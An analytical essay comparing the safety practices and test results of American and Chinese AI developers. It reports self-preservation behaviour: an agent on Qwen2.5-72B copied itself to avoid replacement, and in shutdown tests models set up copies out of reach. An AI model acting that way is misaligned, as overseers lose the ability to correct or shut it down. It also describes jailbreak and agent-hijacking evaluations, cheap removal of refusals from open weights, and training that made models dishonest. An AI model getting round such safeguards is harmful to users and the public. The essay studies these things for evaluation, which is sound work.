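The gap almost disappears in the current harms domain, which depends more than any other on how released models perform in outside tests. Reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's results on safety benchmarks better than they had expected, though DeepSeek's were poor. The domain also covers incidents and military use, which lowered American companies' grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, face lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. American courts and newspapers make such harms easier to find than similar harms in China, so near-equal grades don't establish that the models are equally safe.

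All three Chinese companies got an F in risk assessment because reviewers found little or nothing to assess. A company gets that grade whether it never tested its model for dangerous capabilities or tested it thoroughly and kept the results private.

Existential safety is the graded domain most relevant to AGI, and no company got better than a D+ in it. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy", but graded them above an F because of their research and their support of outside researchers. If any of these companies developed AGI, it would do so without a plan that the panel considers adequate.

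### What the institute can and can't correct for

The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, that it can't verify their claims, and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely discuss it. The Index therefore provides almost no evidence about one of the three hazards in this comparison. The institute also warns that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documents.

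The institute made some allowance for Chinese regulation by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards, drafts and policy documents for each domain. It said it wasn't obvious whether companies were more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards that aren't yet in force, which are common in China. It left reviewers to decide how much credit to give.

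The reviewers seem to have given Chinese companies some credit for their country's regulation. The institute says that the companies' ratings largely reflect this regulation rather than their own safety leadership. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that reviewers of the winter edition had also praised Chinese rules on labelling content and reporting incidents. Without that credit, the Chinese scores might have been even lower. But reviewers could not learn from a summary of the law what the companies had filed privately with the CAC.

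Other features of the Index work against Chinese companies. Some indicators concern European and G7 schemes, which are less relevant to a company based in China. Answering the institute's survey is also an indicator, so a company that ignores it loses marks as well as the chance to supply evidence. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organised that call, so a company's grade depends partly on whether it shares the institute's politics, though American companies lose marks for this too.

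Open release may matter more, since Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish model weights and occupy four of the bottom five places. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's method didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for an indicator such as whether users can remove a model's safeguards by further training, which is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. But a company that plans to release a model openly can still test it for dangerous capabilities first and publish the results.

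### A count of Chinese safety results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked at more Chinese companies but checked only whether they had published safety results for their models. Its search covered 857 models released by nine developers, including Moonshot and ByteDance, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters story carried by the Indian Express in October, 31 of the releases (3.6%) had a safety result that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by the day of launch.

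A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific issue, such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety didn't count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

The 3.6% figure makes disclosure look worse than it is. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes full results only for the largest, its disclosure rate is 12.5%, even though it has reported on the version most likely to be dangerous. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and number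 their versions differently.

SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American companies, so we can't conclude from its count that Chinese companies disclose less. I expect the leading American companies would do better, but not perfectly. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. Neither model would meet the standard of having results by launch.

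More importantly for AGI, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. For example, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the technical documents for DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, didn't mention any safety evaluation before release. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, it noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent security.

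A capability lag doesn't fully explain this silence. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a long document reporting tests of the model's biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 when CAISI evaluated it eight months later, and DeepSeek had OpenAI's document as a guide. So at about the same capability, OpenAI disclosed much more than DeepSeek. American companies had also published such results for weaker models.

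### Whether silence means no testing

Chinese companies certainly run some tests that they don't publish. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that the tests they must submit to regulators take employees many hours, most of them spent on political and social content. Hundreds of the 813 silent releases may therefore have gone through safety tests, but mostly ones that would not reveal a catastrophic risk.

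How much silence tells us depends on how often companies that test also publish. Suppose there is an even chance that a company tests for dangerous capabilities, and that a company with no tests never publishes results. If 90% of companies that test also publish, the chance that a silent company has tested is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If only 20% of them publish, the chance is 44%. Silence from a leading American company would be alarming, because such companies nearly always publish something. Publication is unusual in China, so a Chinese company's silence is weaker evidence.

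A company may also stay silent because of the government. Z.ai once kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, all of which it said were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules restrict how companies disclose vulnerabilities, so a more open company might have had to do the same.

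But a Chinese company that had tested for biological risk and found little would have good reasons to announce the result, since it sells to foreign customers and American officials regularly accuse Chinese developers of neglecting safety. I think the most likely explanation for most of the silence is that these companies do little testing for catastrophic risks, though some may have done tests with results they preferred not to share.

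### What a missing safety framework means

All five American companies have published a safety framework, but DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not. A company without one has to decide which results are too dangerous after it has finished the model, under pressure from customers and competitors. It might have private rules, but outsiders can't check whether it follows them.

Chinese companies have made more general public promises. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had gone further in May 2024 by signing the international commitments agreed in Seoul, whose signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Z.ai still had no framework when the institute graded it, and neither did Mistral, another signatory. One reviewer called the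 commitments that such companies had signed "generic and used only as a reference".

A lack of know-how is a poor explanation for why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed model framework in July 2025. The companies may instead see catastrophic risk as the government's responsibility. The institute suggests that they make fewer commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. China has no binding rule that limits dangerous capabilities, so those channels offer little reassurance. Reviewers said that deferring to the government as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity".

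American companies also publish their frameworks partly because of the law. California now requires them, and the institute links the fuller 2026 versions to approaching American and European deadlines. Publishing a framework is therefore weaker evidence that a company itself cares about safety than it was a few years ago.

Some of the frameworks also do little to constrain the companies. Reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind hasn't made clear who has the authority to stop a launch. xAI's framework contains some useful thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release, so they provide no more protection than having no framework.

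### Pledges that depend on rivals

The most important part of a framework is what the company promises to do when a model is too dangerous. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the model for others. The policy once committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. After Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

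The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own.

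Companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a reckless rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, a careful company that pauses may give up its influence without making anyone safer. But the clauses also make each company's safety depend on its least careful competitor. Suppose ten companies would each abandon their safeguards if any one of them did, and each has a 5% chance of lapsing in a given year for reasons of its own. The chance that at least one lapses, and releases the other nine from their promises, is

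1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Because of such clauses, a missing Chinese framework can make American AI less safe. An American company that can't see a Chinese rival's safeguards may assume there are none and relax its own. Transformer similarly argued that the lack of information about DeepSeek V3.2's testing strengthened the case for American companies to race and cut corners. DeepSeek could weaken that argument by publishing its tests, if it has run any. But if the nearest rival is American, more openness in China wouldn't stop the company from relaxing its safeguards.

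The institute found the same kind of condition in the companies' recent support for slowing down. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that each could verify. Yet OpenAI, which had weakened its promises, paused some of its training in August without waiting for anyone else. Its written pledge was a poor guide to what it did.

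The retreat narrows the difference between the countries but does not remove it. The weakened American frameworks still list risks and thresholds, and outsiders noticed the weakening only because the companies had published both versions. A Chinese company could loosen an internal rule without anyone outside knowing the rule existed.

### Publishing without acting

Published results can also make a model look safer than it is. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test each model before and after adding safeguards, and finds that most report only one of these results. Suppose a model helps with 60% of dangerous requests before safeguards and 2% afterwards. Customers of a closed service get the 2% rate as long as the safeguards hold, but the 60% rate matters more for a model with open weights, because users can remove the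 safeguards. A Chinese developer that published only the lower figure would improve its disclosure record while misleading its readers.

Outside testing is less independent than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI has the final say over which parts of outside testers' reports appear in its system cards. OpenAI was also the only company to tell the institute how the timing of outside tests related to its internal use of a model, and those tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. That is too late if a model can escape control or sabotage its developer's work. OpenAI lost credit for admitting this, while companies that said nothing may have done the same or worse.

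Whistleblower policies show a similar gap between what companies write and what they do. Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish one. Reviewers gave Meta some credit for the policy it described to them, but marked it down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. They found no reports of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which might mean either that employees there can complain safely or that they are too afraid to complain.

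Disclosure is useful even when a company doesn't do what its documents say. If a company reports testing whether a model could help with biological weapons, an outside researcher can point out that the test was too easy, and a regulator can ask why the company ignored a bad result. This scrutiny is most useful before the release of an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it afterward. By SemiAnalysis's count, Chinese developers gave outsiders the chance to scrutinize their testing for nine of their 857 releases.

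## Tests of safeguards against misuse

Company documents can't show whether a safeguard works, but testers can check by asking a model for help with something harmful and counting how often it complies. The best-known comparison of this kind is in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI used a common jailbreak to give DeepSeek and American models overtly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated, answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

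CAISI also ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to hijack them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

Jailbreaking and hijacking harm different people. Users jailbreak a model to get a harmful answer, which may hurt strangers. When someone hijacks an agent, its innocent user may have their passwords stolen. A developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to prevent hijacking, even if it cares little about misuse.

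The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs CAISI, used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and a gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to be due to chance. But the gap could have causes other than Chinese carelessness, and CAISI's later work makes some of them easier to see.

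### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found much stronger safeguards in some areas. One test used 30 requests for help with hacking, all with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the one that worked best on it. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

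GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI let each task run for up to 300 turns and counted the turns before the model or its safeguards stopped it. Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused 26% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). But GLM-5.2 clearly doesn't refuse this work routinely.

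The difference probably comes from how the requests were worded. Nothing in an exploit-development task identifies the user as a criminal, and security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound malicious, which stops careless attackers but not those who leave out their purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answer was correct, so a confident but useless answer counted against a model as much as a dangerous one.

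GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks designed for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is a weaker basis for ranking the models.

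The results for GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 aren't directly comparable because CAISI used different requests and jailbreaks for each model. Still, they make it hard to argue that Chinese developers can't or won't build effective refusals. China hadn't introduced any binding rule on dangerous capabilities in the meantime, so Z.ai probably made the improvements for its own reasons.

The French nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, but SaferAI set the model tasks to carry out. Its test is therefore more like CAISI's exploit-development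 tasks, which GLM-5.2 also never refused.

A model that refuses every request in a field can't help defenders either. Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people exaggerate the benefit to defenders because attackers adapt faster. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week.

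### Hosted models and downloaded models

The main problem with CAISI's comparison is that the American models had extra protection. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. It reached the closed American models through their developers' services, and in the safeguard tests it left the developers' filters on. CAISI acknowledges that the services Z.ai and DeepSeek run themselves might have given different results, particularly on safeguards.

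A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *m* be the share of harmful requests that the model itself answers, and *f* the share of those answers that the company's filters let through. A user then gets a harmful answer with probability

P = *m* × *f*.

A downloaded model has no filters, so *f* is 1. Suppose the American models in the 2025 evaluation were just as easy to jailbreak as R1-0528, with *m* at 94%. Their result of 8% would then require

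*f* = 0.08 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.085,

so the filters would have had to catch more than nine in ten of the harmful answers. Good filters can do that. Early in 2025, Anthropic reported that adding filters to Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which makes *f* about 5%. Filters alone could therefore produce a gap as large as CAISI's between two equally well-trained models.

The filters probably don't account for all of the gap between the 94% and the 8%. Anthropic designed them for a narrow set of topics, such as chemical and biological weapons, whereas CAISI's announcement describes its requests only as overtly malicious. But the two figures can't be read as measures of how well each company trained its model.

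The right set-up depends on the question.

| Chinese model | American model | What a difference in compliance would show |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | Hosted, with filters | What a user can get from each |
| Hosted, with filters | Hosted, with filters | How well each company protects its own service |
| Downloaded | Downloaded | How well each company trained refusals into its model |

CAISI's comparison of Chinese models with closed American ones, in the first row, is the right one for judging the risk from models in circulation today. The second row would be more relevant if both countries' developers kept an AGI closed. The China Media Project's tests of Qwen3-Max provide some informal evidence for that row. The testers said the model's safeguards were easy to get around, and they could only have reached it through a hosted service because Alibaba has not published its weights.

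The third row is possible because OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 and CAISI included it among the four American models in the DeepSeek evaluation. CAISI's announcement gives only a single figure for the American models, 8%. If that is a simple average of the four, gpt-oss answered at most 4 × 8 = 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. That is about a third of R1-0528's rate. On that assumption, open release doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, and DeepSeek's training produced much less reliable refusals than OpenAI's.

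In January 2025, the American networking company Cisco used an automated jailbreak to put 50 harmful requests to six models. Another American open-weight model did about as badly as DeepSeek's.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% |
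| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

The American models differed by up to 70 percentage points, and two from the same company differed by 60. The apparent gap between the countries therefore depends on which American model is compared with DeepSeek's. The gap was only two requests out of 50 with Meta's Llama, but much larger with o1-preview.

### What open release does to a safeguard

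All these tests measure how easily someone can use prompts to get a model to help with harmful tasks. An attacker who has the weights can instead retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so CAISI describes its results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

Removing refusals from an open model is cheap, so they mainly stop people who lack the skill to remove them or don't bother. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 removing them from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests may therefore be hardly safer against an attacker with modest technical skill than one that refuses 5%.

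Resistance to hijacking survives open release much better than refusals do, because the person running the agent wants that protection and has no reason to remove it. Open weights let attackers practise on their own copy without anyone noticing, but attackers can't alter the copy the victim uses. GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking is therefore worth more in practice than its refusals.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data for a fairly small model. The model still had little knowledge of the subject after they retrained it on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material (a token is a word or part of one). However, a user could paste the information into a prompt, and filtering is harder to apply to hacking, which draws on the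 same skills as ordinary programming.

Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model, such as Google, can block a jailbreak for every user and close the accounts of people who used it. Z.ai can improve its own service, but it can't change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

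The cheap retraining worked on an American model, so this weakness isn't specific to Chinese models. It supports the claim about Chinese AGI only if a Chinese developer would publish an AGI's weights.

### How other evaluators rank the models

Researchers mostly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also tested both countries' models. Their senior member, Zeng Yi, also graded companies for the AI Safety Index. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. The researchers found Anthropic's Claude models safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT models level with them or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent under attack.

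This ranking doesn't divide the models by country. It puts DeepSeek, which did very badly in CAISI's tests, ahead of two American families. One reason is that Tong and colleagues covered privacy, hate speech, embodied robots, environmental harm and eight industries, as well as weapons and hacking, so a weakness in one area has little effect on a model's overall position. They also found that nearly all the models did well on ordinary harmful content and in industrial settings, but much worse on risks from autonomous agents, scientific research and loss of control.

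Jailbreaks changed the models' ranking. The Llama models looked safe when testers asked directly, but jailbreaks raised their failure rate on ordinary harmful content several-fold or more. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks well, and some failed less often with them than without. Of two versions of the same DeepSeek model, the one optimised for long reasoning, V3.2-Speciale, was less safe on many measures. DeepSeek's overall ranking therefore depends partly on which of its models testers choose.

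Concordia AI publishes repeated tests on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. An earlier edition, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, gave each model a risk index for hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. The GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk in all four. Risk for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese family, spiked early and then declined. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favour American companies, so these results are useful support for CAISI's view that the best American models are better protected. The later declines also support the impression from GLM-5.2 that Chinese safeguards have improved. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

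*ELBench*, a test of AI models for use in education, gives almost the opposite ranking on refusals. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from Chinese universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested nine models. Their test included 250 requests that they thought a model should refuse and 100 adversarial prompts.

| Model | Country | Refused when it should | Withstood adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
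| Safe-InnoSpark | China | 99.7% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.7% | 43.0% |
| InnoSpark-235B | China | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 61.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 50.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 42.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 39.5% | 100% |

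Four of the six Chinese models refused between 94.7% and 99.7% of the direct requests, compared with 39.5% to 50.4% for the American models. GPT-5.4 refused the fewest but withstood every adversarial prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused nearly all the direct requests but withstood fewer than half of the adversarial prompts. A tester who used only direct requests would conclude that Chinese models are much safer.

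Much of the gap in refusals comes from the choice of requests. Some requests concern privacy, crime and dangerous instructions, which Jiang and colleagues call universal harm. Others concern state governance, "core values", and ethnic and religious matters, where the right answer depends on Chinese norms. The gap between the two countries' models was 28.9 percentage points larger on these Chinese topics than on universal harm. The average gap across all requests is about 44 points, so if each kind made up half of the total, the gap would be about 58 points on the Chinese topics and 29 on universal harm.

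The Chinese models therefore refused more often even when the request would be dangerous in any country. This may be partly because American developers rely less on outright refusal. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give a limited, safe answer where they can. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on a separate set of harmful requests that called for steering the student towards something constructive, so its low refusal rate doesn't mean that it helped with the requests it didn't refuse. Refusal also has a drawback, since models with higher safety scores tended to score lower for practical teaching (a correlation of −0.83 across the nine models).

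The adversarial results vary too much within each country to support a national ranking. The American models average 81%, and the four general-purpose Chinese models average 70%, or 60% without Doubao. Gemini did worse than most of the Chinese models. DeepSeek's two models differ by almost 25 points, even though they are from the same generation. With only 100 prompts, a difference of less than about 14 points between two middling scores could easily be due to chance.

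The language of a test can also change its results. Deng, Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in languages with little training data as in widely used ones. English and Chinese are both widely used, so the difference between them should be smaller. But developers probably test most thoroughly in their customers' main language, so a test in only one language may favour models from developers whose customers mainly use it. In *ELBench* it is hard to separate any effect of language from the effect of Chinese norms.

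The choice of attack may matter most. *A Safety Report*, a study by Ma, Wang and colleagues led by Fudan University in Shanghai, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast alongside the Chinese models Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8. All were highly vulnerable under adversarial testing, with safety rates below 6% in the worst cases. A test will show little difference between countries if its attack is strong enough to defeat every model, or if it is so easy that every model passes. The large gaps appear between these extremes, where the tester's choices matter most.

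Evaluators' loyalties don't explain the disagreement very well. CAISI praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and the Beijing team ranked Claude first. Findings that go against an evaluator's likely sympathies deserve extra weight, and these two suggest that Anthropic's safeguards are strong and that Z.ai's have improved. They are much weaker evidence about American or Chinese developers in general.

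### Weak safeguards and total risk

A model with weak safeguards is dangerous only if it can do something harmful, so safeguards and capabilities have to be measured separately. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks, but it was much less capable than the best American models. The testers gave it 41 known flaws to exploit, and it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

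Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. The testers switched off the American companies' filters to measure ability. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, so the comparison doesn't show which model would be most useful to a criminal.

A rough estimate has to combine ability with safeguards. Suppose an American model would succeed in 70% of attempts without its safeguards, and the safeguards let through a share *x* of attempts. Kimi K3 succeeds in 10% and stops none. The American model is then more useful to an attacker if

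0.7*x* > 0.1, which means *x* > 0.14.

If the American model's safeguards let through more than one attempt in seven, it is the more dangerous of the two, even though its safeguards are better. If they let through 8%, it would succeed in 5.6% of attempts, about half the Chinese model's rate. These figures come from only ten attempts per model on a simulated network with no defenders, where the attacker starts with access. Neither country's models would do as well against a properly defended company.

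The per-attempt comparison also leaves out what happens after a failure. Someone who attacks a model through a hosted service leaves a record and may lose the account, while someone with a downloaded model can keep trying in private until an attempt succeeds. The number of people with access also matters, and CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

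Researchers who study open release often ask about marginal risk instead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines this as how much a new model increases risk compared with what is already available. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, anyone could already download GLM-5.2, which didn't refuse exploit development either. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, so the new model added six steps for an attacker who couldn't get past American safeguards. It added little for a skilled group that already had access to a stronger American model.

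Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding on a single release, but it can understate the combined effect of several. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release looks acceptable, and after a few years people can freely download a model that nobody would have approved in one step.

The same distinction helps explain Concordia AI's findings. Its risk index reflects both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In August 2026, a few weeks after launching version 2.0 of its platform, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Three months earlier, it had reported better safeguards against misuse. These findings can both be true if models' dangerous abilities grew faster than their safeguards improved. Suppose a model's dangerous ability rises from 20 to 80 on some scale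 while its safeguards' failure rate halves from 50% to 25%. Multiplying the two gives 10 before and 20 after, so the risk doubles even though the safeguards fail half as often.

### Comparing models of equal capability

The tests above mostly compare models that were available at about the same time. Matching them by capability would replace the newest American models with older ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier in hacking. A fair match for GLM-5.2 would therefore be a closed model from about the winter of 2025–26.

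CAISI's tests partly allow such a comparison. The American models in its security and safeguard tests included Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2 and came out four months earlier. So GLM-5.2's higher rate of answering sensitive biology questions doesn't come only from comparing it with much newer American models. But two models with the same hacking ability may know different amounts of biology.

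Cisco's results allow another rough comparison. DeepSeek's R1 had similar reasoning abilities to OpenAI's o1-preview and was released about four months later. R1 answered all 50 harmful requests, while o1-preview answered 26% of them. Releasing later should have helped DeepSeek, so its lag behind OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. However, o1-preview may have benefited from filters that R1, as a downloadable model, lacks.

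A good result for a Chinese model would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have copied an American company's methods or trained the model on an American model's outputs (distillation), which could have passed on some of that model's refusals.

The most useful evidence would be how each developer behaves when its own model first becomes dangerous. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 even though the model would develop exploits without refusing. Two months later it was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it considered so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further by requiring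 organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws, with no end date for the restriction. Moonshot may be moving in the same direction, since Concordia AI's newsletter reported in late October that Kimi was curbing cyber offence.

This sequence fits the idea that developers add protections as their models become more dangerous, and that Chinese companies are doing so later because their models reached that point later. That would explain part of the gap in tests run on the same date. But delay is riskier for a company that publishes weights. OpenAI can add a filter to a hosted model the day it discovers a new danger, whereas Z.ai has to discover the danger before it releases the weights.

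## Deception and unauthorised action in tests and in use

Refusal tests measure protection against misuse, because they check how a model responds to harmful requests. People could still lose control of a model that refused every such request if it hid its failures from its developers or took computing power without permission. A model that helps anyone with anything is dangerous if misused, but it may still stop when its operator tells it to. Tests of deception and unauthorised action measure the risk of losing control more directly, because they check for behaviour that would make a more capable system hard to correct.

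These tests are also harder to run and to interpret. The tester has to invent a situation that gives a model some reason to lie or exceed its instructions. A false statement may just be a mistake, so careful researchers count it as deceptive only if it contradicts information the model evidently had.

### Self-copying and honesty in the Shanghai tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests American and Chinese models side by side. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), it sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for several severe risks, and none reached a red zone. Most were in the green zone for deception and for copying themselves. Only some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were in the yellow zone for these risks.

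In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added a harder test of self-copying to version 1.5 of that report. Each model ran a service on a group of computers and had instructions to keep it available, while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. A model could launch more copies in the same place, where the process would remove them too, or set up a separate copy that the process couldn't reach. The averages below give equal weight to each model and setting. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

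| Country | Models | Launched a copy | Set up a separate copy | Launched more than three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek (2), Qwen (8) | 56% | 6% | 19% |
| United States | Llama (4), Claude (3), GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 19% | 41% |

American models copied themselves more often and more excessively, but ability explains this better than nationality. Most of the Chinese models tested were small Qwen models that couldn't work out how to escape the shutdowns, and none of Meta's Llama models managed it either. DeepSeek-V3 was capable enough, and behaved much like the stronger American models. It set up a separate copy in 50% of runs and launched too many copies in 80%, compared with 40% and 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.

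The instructions in this test told the model to take whatever measures were appropriate, so copying was not disobedience. The excess copies are more worrying. *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, in The Straits Times, describes a March 2025 Fudan University experiment that came closer to unauthorised action. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B learned that it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another computing environment without being told to. In the Shanghai test, the same model launched copies in 80% of runs but never set up a separate one.

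Liu and colleagues also studied how training can make models dishonest. They retrained four open-weight models, three Chinese and one from Google, on data that contained some wrong medical answers. When just 1% of the data was bad, the dishonesty of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B under pressure rose by about 30 percentage points on questions unrelated to medicine. Training on the conversations that biased users liked best also made models less honest.

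This experiment shows how a company that checked its training data badly might produce a deceptive model without intending to or noticing. It did not measure which country's models are more honest to begin with, and nobody has compared how well American and Chinese companies check their training data.

### Fourteen models and nine kinds of risk

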